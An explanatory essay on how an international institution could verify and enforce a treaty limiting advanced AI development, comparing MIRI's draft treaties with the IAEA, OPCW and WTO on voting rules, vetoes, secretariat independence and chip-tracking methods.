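# What an international body governing advanced AI would need to do: verification, rule clarification, dispute settlement, revision and enforcement

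## What an institution adds to a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, the states that consent to it, which are called its parties. An international institution is a standing body with its own powers that states create to carry out an agreement. It may employ inspectors, settle what an unclear rule requires, hear complaints, or declare that a member has broken its obligations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors, governments have so far set up forums and scientific panels. None of these bodies inspects states' compliance with a treaty that limits how capable AI may become.

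Formal institutions among governments are fairly recent. Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, identify the first as the commission that the Rhine states established in 1815 to regulate traffic on the river. The number of these institutions rose from about 50 to 80 between the world wars, passed 200 by the 1970s and 300 by the early 1990s, and then levelled off. States also abandon them, and more than a third of those that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992.

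Treaties and institutions do not always exist together. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, points out that most bilateral treaties have no organisation behind them. (The paper uses "institution" more broadly, for any explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate, even diplomatic immunity. The narrower sense of an organisation is more useful for AI, where much of the difficulty lies in who would do the work.) An institution can also be older than the treaty it serves. The IAEA's statute dates from 1956, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which gave the agency its best-known job, entered into force only in 1970.

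### What a treaty on advanced AI might say

Few proposals for governing advanced AI include treaty language. One exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains a full model agreement with commentary on its articles. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The agreement is called the MIRI draft below.

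Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which they think may take decades. Their argument starts from the fact that an automated training process shapes a system's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the system's goals from those weights or set the goals by hand. Developers have not yet solved easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards, and a failure with a superhuman system might leave no second chance. The halt has to be global because one such system anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues don't claim that extinction is certain, but they hold that even a 10% chance is far more risk than governments accept from, say, the nuclear industry.

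People who reject this argument usually dispute one of its premises. A short pause might be enough if early human-level AI could do most of the research needed to make later systems safe. Scher and colleagues call that plan an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems would have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable, before anyone knew how to make them so. They also acknowledge that their own plan would forgo some benefits of better AI, give up the American technological lead, leak sensitive information through inspections, and create some new openings for authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it does not exist.

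The rules depend on two quantities. One is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs prior approval, must be monitored and may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers do not need permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, and officials may grant exceptions for work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

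The other quantity is hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) must be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely reach the limit.

The hardware limit reinforces the limit on training compute. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that the draft uses for counting, so sixteen perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes roughly a week and a run of 10^24 takes roughly two years. Both would take longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. Someone who stayed under the hardware limit could train a small model unobserved, but training a forbidden one would take years.

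Finally, the draft bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its ceiling on training would be stricter than a freeze at 2025 scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Those models would stay in use.

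Readers who think a halt is a mistake can still use the draft as a test case, because a treaty that licensed large training runs instead of forbidding them would also need someone to count the chips and check what they were running.

### What parties can do with a text alone

If states adopted these rules without creating an institution, they would fall back on the general law of treaties, most of which is set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Parties must perform their treaties in good faith. The convention has rules for interpreting treaties but appoints no general interpreter, so each party interprets the text for itself, and no party's interpretation binds another. Each party also decides, from whatever evidence it can gather, whether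 the others are complying.

The convention's main remedy for a breach is to release the other parties from their obligations. A material breach, roughly a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, entitles the other side of a bilateral treaty to suspend or terminate it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it only between itself and the violator. If one party's breach radically changes every party's position, as it would under a disarmament agreement, any innocent party may suspend its own performance. A state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

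Some treaties can work with almost no institution. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water gives almost no authority to any outside body. It can work this way because the forbidden act is easy to describe, other states can detect fallout from an atmospheric explosion with their own instruments, and a single illegal test does not give the violator an immediate, decisive advantage.

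An AI agreement would have none of those advantages. A state that caught another party training a superintelligence would gain the legal right to train its own, which would restart the race the treaty was meant to end. Three months may also exceed the breakout time, the interval between the start of a prohibited activity and the point when the violator has what the agreement was supposed to prevent. The other parties also have to know about a violation before they can use any remedy, and a treaty's text alone can't detect one.

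The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectorate. It entered into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then expanded a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

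Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined violators while exposing defensive research and commercial secrets. The objection is a serious one for AI too, because a developer's code and model weights are valuable and easy to copy. But AI may be easier to verify because, as Scher and colleagues stress, frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In that respect it is more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria in a flask, at least for now.

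Even honest, well-informed parties can disagree about what a treaty's words mean. The MIRI draft's operative definition of superintelligence is an AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. The draft therefore presumes that any project that breaks its computing limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. But parties could still dispute the terms used to set those limits. The drafters acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude spellcheckers, and they leave a precise definition of "AI chips" to an unwritten technical annex. Without an interpreter, the United States and China could each settle such questions in its own favour and claim full compliance.

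Technical progress makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The lower threshold would then give only as much protection as the upper one does now, and the upper one would give very little. The draft's research ban is meant to slow this trend, but its drafters doubt that they can stop it entirely, and a single invention can outpace it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself. A treaty without an institution can change only when its parties negotiate an amendment and, in most cases, ratify it at home.

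### Centralisation and independence

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, assume that states use organisations to pursue their own ends. They identify centralisation and independence as the two properties that make organisations useful for this.

Centralisation means that a single, stable organisation carries out shared tasks. If a hundred states each inspected all the others, they would need 9,900 separate inspection arrangements, each with its own access rules and disputes, whereas a single inspectorate would need only a hundred. The inspectorate also accumulates records and trained staff, and its members don't have to call a conference each time something looks unusual.

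Independence means that the institution can act with some autonomy from its members within a defined field. A rival's intelligence service may correctly report a hidden data centre and still fail to convince other states, because they know it has an interest in the answer. Inspectors who answer to the whole membership are easier to believe, and states are often more willing to let them in.

An organisation can have considerable centralisation but little independence, as the MIRI draft shows. The draft creates a single technical body to keep the registers of chips and maintain the limits. But American and Chinese inspectors must each approve every monitored training run in writing, and the body passes its information to both governments so that they can carry on their own verification. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement deliberately, to give each power the assurance it wants while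 restricting its freedom of action as little as possible.

Realists, who treat power as the main organising principle of world affairs, regard institutions as little more than a cover for powerful states. Koremenos and colleagues grant part of this, since states rarely let an institution become a significant actor in its own right. But they observe that governments fight hard over institutional design, which they would have little reason to do if design changed nothing. In one of their examples, the UN already had an agency for intellectual property, yet the countries that produce most patents moved the subject into the World Trade Organization (WTO) because enforcement was better there. The move shows that design matters, but also that powerful states choose the design that suits them.

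### How much authority states have handed over

Treaty regimes differ widely in how far they go beyond the text of a treaty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares them on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which rules legally bind states. Precision is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define what states must or must not do. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 test ban, for example, scores high on obligation and fairly high on precision but has almost no delegation.

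The table grades five regimes on this scale. Abbott and colleagues graded the US–Soviet treaties and the WTO. The other three grades come from applying their definitions to each regime's main features, with "moderate" meaning administrative or operational delegation without a court.

| Regime | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What the parties handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | High | Low | Low | Almost nothing; a small support office helps with meetings and paperwork |
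| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low | Nothing to outsiders; the two governments inspect each other and talk in a joint commission |
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | High | High | Moderate | Inspection, and a board that can report violations to the Security Council |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | High | High | Moderate | Inspection, including at short notice, and a council that judges compliance |
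| WTO | High | High or low, depending on the agreement | High | Binding rulings on disputes between members |

The biggest practical difference is between the second and third rows. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, so each side could see much of what the other was doing. But when the United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, the joint commission could only discuss the accusation, not rule on it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The IAEA and the OPCW have staff who belong to neither side, and councils that can reach a finding even if the accused state objects.

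An institution with extensive delegated authority on paper can also fail in practice. In 2000, Abbott and colleagues described the WTO's appellate tribunal as having significant, though not yet fully proven, authority. In December 2019, the tribunal lost the quorum it needed to hear appeals, after the United States blocked new appointments.

The scale measures an arrangement's form, not its effects. Abbott and colleagues exclude compliance from their definition so that researchers can test whether legalisation improves it, and they do not claim that more legalisation is better. Where states contest the norms and guard their autonomy, a softer arrangement may be the only one available, but it can be made stricter later. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention, gained precise limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, and then developed a procedure for handling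 non-compliance. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

Precision and delegation can also conflict. *The Concept of Legalization* counts both as marks of a highly legalised regime, but *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a precise rule may be a sign of low delegation, because it leaves less for anyone else to decide. For AI, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP is clear but will become outdated. Authority to change the limit keeps it current but requires trusting whoever holds that authority. The MIRI draft tries to combine precision and delegation by writing the numbers into the text and letting its technical body change them, subject to a veto by either of the two leading powers.

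### Five functions, in working order

Such an institution has five functions: verification, rule clarification, dispute settlement, revision and response to violations. A hypothetical case under the MIRI draft shows how they connect.

Inspectors visit a company that has declared no large clusters. They find three groups of 12 H100s in neighbouring buildings, joined by a link that carries 20 gigabits per second. Each group is under the limit of 16, but together they are well over it. The inspectors are doing verification, which means gathering and judging evidence about compliance. Verification establishes these facts, but they don't settle whether this is one cluster or three.

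Under the draft, chips form a single cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The link here is too slow to count, but somebody has to decide whether neighbouring buildings are "co-located", and the answer should hold for every party and every later case. This step, rule clarification, gives the next stage a rule with a known meaning.

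If the answer is that separate buildings don't count as co-located, the case depends on whether the three groups ever worked on the same job. The inspectors read the logs as evidence that they did, a rival government accuses the host state of sheltering an illegal cluster, and the host state denies it. Dispute settlement resolves this disagreement between particular parties, about facts, law or both, by ruling on what happened and whether it broke the agreement. Over time it also builds a record of cases in which the rules fitted badly.

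Revision starts from that record. If developers have learned to train across links slower than 25 gigabits per second, the limit is too high, and careful interpretation cannot fix it. The institution lowers the limit for the future and gives owners time to adjust. Those who handle violations then have a rule that matches the technology, and can distinguish a party surprised by an outdated definition from one that set out to cheat.

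After a ruling that the treaty has been violated, the consequences can range from a demand for correction to loss of access to chips, sanctions and, in the MIRI draft, action to disrupt the offending project. Member states control most of these measures, which limits what any institution can promise. Koremenos and colleagues argue that an arrangement relying on its members to impose sanctions lasts only if those members have their own incentives to impose them.

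## Organs, voting rules and vetoes

Most treaty institutions have three main organs. An assembly of all the parties usually meets once a year to set general policy and elect members of a smaller council. The council meets more often and makes most decisions about particular states. A secretariat of permanent staff, under a director-general, carries out inspections and prepares decisions for the other two organs. Some institutions also have a tribunal to rule on legal disputes, while others rely on an existing court such as the International Court of Justice.

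Under the IAEA's statute, every member has one vote in the General Conference, but the conference has little say in individual cases. If inspectors conclude that a state has broken its undertakings, the Director General passes their report to the 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether to find non-compliance. After a finding, the Board must call on the state to correct the breach and must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off technical assistance. The conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. The Board's voting rule therefore matters most to an accused state.

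### The same accusation under different rules

In a hypothetical council of five states, inspectors report that one member, A, has hidden a large computing cluster. A denies it, its ally B supports the denial, and C, D and E believe the inspectors. The council must decide whether to adopt the report as its own finding.

Whether the accused may vote can matter as much as the size of the majority required. Under simple majority voting, the finding against A passes by three votes to two. If the rule required two-thirds of the votes cast, three out of five would not be enough. But if A had to sit out, the finding would pass even under the two-thirds rule, with three of the four votes.

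Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no voting member objects. A's objection would therefore block the decision even if the council had forty members and the other thirty-nine believed the inspectors.

Under reverse consensus, the finding takes effect unless every voting member opposes it. C alone could put it into effect, even if the other four objected. A would have no protection if the inspectors were wrong and C supported the finding only out of hostility, so the rule makes sense only when people whom both sides trust have examined the case first.

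### Rules in force

The IAEA's Board decides most questions, including non-compliance, by a simple majority of those present and voting. No member has a veto, and the statute does not bar an accused state that sits on the Board from voting. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to sites where one party suspects another of cheating. An inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and votes to stop it. That takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, any nine of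 the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule has had no real test.

The WTO uses reverse consensus for rulings in trade disputes. A panel of independent experts decides the case, and its report is adopted automatically unless one side appeals or the member states reject it by consensus. The winning state would have to join that consensus, which it would rarely have reason to do. Before 1995, adoption needed an ordinary consensus, so the losing state could block it. But the WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing appeal judges, so the United States could disable the appellate tribunal on its own by blocking appointments.

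In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, though states have rarely insisted on this. The requirement doesn't cover decisions on sanctions or force, so an accused permanent member may vote in its own case. In February 2022, 11 members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia's vote alone defeated it.

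### MIRI's two designs

MIRI has produced two draft AI treaties with very different organs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the three usual organs. The MIRI draft of November 2025 keeps much the same limits on chips and training but drops the assembly and starts with a two-member council.

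| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Conference of the Parties, one vote each, at least once a year | None; a review conference every three years |
| Council | 15 seats: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Staff | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
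| Finding of a violation | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Change to technical rules | Majority of the council, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | The technical body acts, but any council member can veto |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Regular budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |

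If Anyone Builds It proposes a treaty council on which five great powers would have permanent seats but no vetoes. Eight of the fifteen members could vote to send inspectors to any party, including the United States. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would require two-thirds of the council, so the ten elected members could do either even if all five permanent members objected.

The November draft moves nearly all of this power to Washington and Beijing. The council may invite other governments to join its debates, but they can't vote. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council needn't adopt them, and it can amend the treaty for all parties by its own consensus.

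### How an accused power could block its own case

Suppose Chinese analysts suspect that the United States has an undeclared cluster at a military base in Nevada, and China asks for a challenge inspection. Under the November draft, an inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States can block it by objecting, and does. A whistleblower then sends documents to China, which asks the council to find a violation. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. It doesn't define the word, but a finding that can lead to sanctions or the loss of chips almost certainly qualifies. The United States objects again and blocks the finding. China could likewise block inspections of its own sites and findings against itself.

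The draft doesn't require the accused member to step aside, which is the usual remedy. Adding that rule wouldn't help, because on a council of two the accuser would then decide alone.

Each power could also protect its friends. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in a country friendly with China, it would need China's consent to inspect. Russia protected Syria in a similar way in 2017, when it used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government, its ally, for a sarin attack. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in their own assembly, where nobody has a veto, to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Under the November draft, states would have no second organ to turn to if a power blocked an inspection.

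The council's review of the use of force has the same weakness. Under the draft, a party with credible evidence that a project is aiming at superintelligence may sabotage or even bomb it. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but if the attacker sits on the council, it can block a finding against itself.

Under the September treaty, neither power could do any of this with its own vote. But both texts still give the accused a weaker form of veto, because the inspected party must approve the members of the inspection team. A government could reject one name after another until the evidence was gone. Iran used a comparable right in 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

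### Can independent verification make up for it?

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each keep verifying compliance independently, using their own intelligence services and everything the technical body collects, rather than depend on the council for assurance. They defend the council's membership by arguing that these two countries are the leading AI powers, that no agreement could work without them, and that having few decision-makers lets the agreement adapt quickly.

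This answers much of the objection as it applies between the two powers. If China's own intelligence officers are convinced that the United States is cheating, China can believe them and respond without a vote. A refused inspection would also make China wary.

The answer is much less convincing for secret military sites, where challenge inspections would matter most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, and describe challenge inspections as a critical function of the agreement. Satellite images can reveal the power lines and cooling equipment of a large data centre, but they can't show what the chips are computing. Refusal of an inspection wouldn't settle the question either, since an innocent government has good reasons to keep foreigners out of a military base. The power that suspected a violation would have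 to act on a guess or do nothing, and the draft allows it to use force on evidence it assesses for itself.

Separate verification also does little for the other parties. When the United States and China disagreed about a site, every other government would have to decide which of them to believe, which would make it hard to build a coalition for sanctions.

The argument about capability is stronger. The five recognised nuclear powers can tolerate majority voting at the IAEA partly because the NPT doesn't oblige them to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspectors. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would have to inspect the leading powers above all. Still, China, Russia and the United States all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can veto an inspection of itself. The American Congress then weakened that commitment with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse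 an inspection that may threaten national security. Great powers may therefore accept a treaty that gives them no veto and still find ways to block inspections.

Letting inspections go ahead by default might be easier than changing the council's membership. The November draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory. Within that cap, an inspection could go ahead on request unless both powers opposed it. Each power would then have a right to inspect the other, and the cap would limit harassment. A government could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, whereas the present text gives it the right to refuse. Without an independent judge, the same rule wouldn't work for findings of a violation, because every accusation would automatically become a finding.

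Iran's nuclear deal contained a reversed default of this kind. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal in 2015, if one participant complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom filed such a complaint in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions but could not veto the return of the old ones.

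### When a veto reduces risk

Some vetoes make an AI agreement safer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with a built-in device that enforces rules about their use. The device accepts new rules only if designated governments approve them. Because the old rules expire, if all of these governments must approve, any of them can halt the AI industry by withholding consent.

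The paper suggests this might be desirable, because AI development could have existential consequences and would then need the agreement of all the major stakeholders. The veto might cover only chips for research and development. Chips that run existing AI systems, particularly critical ones, could operate under permanent rules that prevent their use for research, so those systems would keep running during a diplomatic quarrel.

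When states fail to agree about these chips, research stops. The November draft has the same effect on medium-sized training runs, because it requires joint American and Chinese approval for them. But when the council deadlocks over a challenge inspection, the suspected project continues. A treaty could therefore keep the two powers' vetoes over permission to train and remove their vetoes over inspections.

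### Votes for smaller states

The founders of the IAEA argued over how much power to give the technologically advanced countries. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) traces the negotiations from the American draft of 1955, which proposed a board of 16. Five seats would go to leading contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five more to other main producers and contributors of nuclear material, and only six to states elected by the General Conference. Burma warned of a monopoly, and Denmark of a new division of nations into unequal groups. India's delegate predicted "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a major producer of uranium ore, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers.

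The negotiators settled on a board of 23 with both kinds of seat, and later amendments enlarged it. Today the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions is not represented among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another 22. The advanced states have secure seats, but they hold a minority of the votes and have no veto.

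This formula has an advantage over both MIRI designs because it sets a criterion for the privileged seats and allows their holders to change. The September treaty uses a list of great powers from 1945, so Russia gets a permanent seat and the Netherlands does not, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The November draft leaves room for states with leverage over AI development, but because it requires consensus, each new member would bring another veto. Adding a member to a council that votes by majority would hinder decisions much less.

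A criterion for allocating seats can itself cause disputes. Egypt wanted countries that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it, and governments would surely fight over any ranking of countries in AI. Seats are also hard to redistribute once states hold them. Mayhew notes that an amendment adopted in 1999 to enlarge the IAEA's Board was still not in force in 2026 because too few members had accepted it.

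Smaller states have a good claim to a vote. They would accept inspections and give up AI research under the treaty, and if superintelligence threatens everyone, as MIRI believes, they have as much at stake as the two leading powers. They could also judge the accusations those powers make against each other. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in which all states would have equal standing in the assembly, so that advanced countries could not dominate it.

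Huang also acknowledges that differences among the IAEA's members often produce deadlock. The organisation he proposes would leave military AI to other treaties, which makes equal votes easier for great powers to accept. They would find equal votes much harder to accept in a treaty that sent inspectors into American and Chinese military data centres. Small states can also trade votes for aid or vote with a patron, which would make them less neutral than they appear.

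States without a veto could be allowed to opt out of decisions they dislike. In the chip scheme above, a country that rejected new rules could follow a stricter basic set and keep running its existing AI systems. That may suit countries with no frontier developers, but according to the paper, major states would probably not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

### The independence of the secretariat

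The council's voting members will usually depend on facts the secretariat gathers. The IAEA's statute therefore forbids staff to take instructions from any outside source, and member states promise not to influence them. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval. The Director General is under the Board's control, but the statute has no clause for early recall.

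Iraq shows both the value and the limits of such independence. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons programmes. The following month, the IAEA's Director General reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States went to war anyway, and searches after the invasion confirmed the inspectors' finding.

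A powerful member can also try to remove the head of the organisation. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors. The United States paid about a fifth of the organisation's budget, and its threat to withhold money put pressure on the other members. They dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international administrative tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

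Both MIRI designs let the council recall the Director-General without stating any grounds, and the articles that create the staff don't ban outside instructions. Both set a four-year term, renewable once, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason not to offend those who grant it. Renewal requires the support of ten of 15 states in September's version and of both powers in November's. Neither power could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could refuse to appoint a successor, and November's draft doesn't provide for an acting head.

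Funding gives each of the two powers similar leverage. The November draft requires their consensus to adopt the budget and draws regular funding from council members alone, so either power could deprive the technical body of money without formally leaving the treaty. Spreading the cost among all parties, as the September treaty does, would make the body less dependent on any one of them, though the largest economies would still pay the most.

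The case for tighter control is that these staff would have unusual power. They would keep the registers of the world's AI chips, see developers' training code and propose limits on research. Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions for little benefit, which is one reason they subject the technical body to a veto. But a veto over new restrictions doesn't require control over what inspectors report. A treaty could leave the rules to governments while protecting the staff's right to publish what they find, and it could allow recall only for misconduct that an outside tribunal has confirmed.

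An IAEA member also loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, unless the General Conference excuses it. On MIRI's council of two, if one power lost its vote under the same rule, the other would make every decision alone.

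## Routine verification: declarations, monitoring and inspection

Routine verification applies to every party all the time, whether or not anyone suspects it of cheating. Each party declares its chips, the facilities that hold them and its planned training runs. The institution's staff check the declaration against other evidence, monitor what the chips are doing, and report a judgement to the council. The IAEA does this for nuclear material at more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, some 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that reveal tampering with equipment or material. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI chips, though researchers have designed many of the parts and tested a few of them in 2026.

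### What a party declares

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues starts with a register of chips. Each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to move every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s into declared facilities and send the technical body a list of the chips. The list must include their location, type, number, any serial numbers, and how they are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within its own territory, and wait for the technical body to approve the move. Inspectors may observe the move. In an emergency, the party can move chips first and report afterwards.

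The register is useful only if no chip can drop out of it unnoticed, so broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body has overseen their destruction. Parties must also keep their chips in few enough places for inspectors to cover. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport.

The 120-day deadline is tight. Intelligence services probably already know where the largest data centres are, but some countries might have to build new facilities before they could consolidate their smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative in which parties would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give parties more time to hide smaller sites.

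A party must make a separate declaration for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It must provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation to get written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

### Checking the declaration

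To catch a false declaration, inspectors have to compare it with evidence that the party didn't supply. For example, parties to the Montreal Protocol had reported ending production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions were rising again, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

For AI, the most useful outside evidence is the record of chip production and sales. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared facility. The MIRI draft requires this, and requires AI chip production to stop at any factory where inspectors can't do it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap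 and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system, with a global registry, records of each change of custody and identity checks on buyers.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could match 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

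Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of individual data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. The catalogue is limited to very large sites by design, and a government that could demand sales records and question technicians should be able to locate a much larger share.

Electricity use provides another check. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. If a party declared 5,000 H100s at a site that drew enough power for 10,000, inspectors would have good reason to ask about the difference. There might be an innocent explanation, since cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock.

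Inspectors then visit to count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras that would show if anyone removed equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that such inspections could begin immediately if inspectors were allowed in.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely. Trusted servers send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. They think chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this.

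*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a similar comparison, classing on-site inspection as established but invasive and location checks based on response times as new but not invasive. It recommends such methods for enforcing American export controls. Using them there would give governments a chance to find faults before a treaty depended on the methods.

### Monitoring what the chips are doing

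A correct count of chips doesn't show what they are computing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for users, which is called inference. The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models, so inspectors have to tell it apart from training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four parts. Verifiers must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computation, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as acceptable results on a safety test. They must also account for all the computing done at known data centres, and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

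Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They think that each could, if fully developed, verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it needs | How ready Baker and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Differences between declared work and the chip's own logs | Trustworthy chip designs and suppliers; perhaps replacement of insecure chips | Some features are common already, but severe security problems remain |
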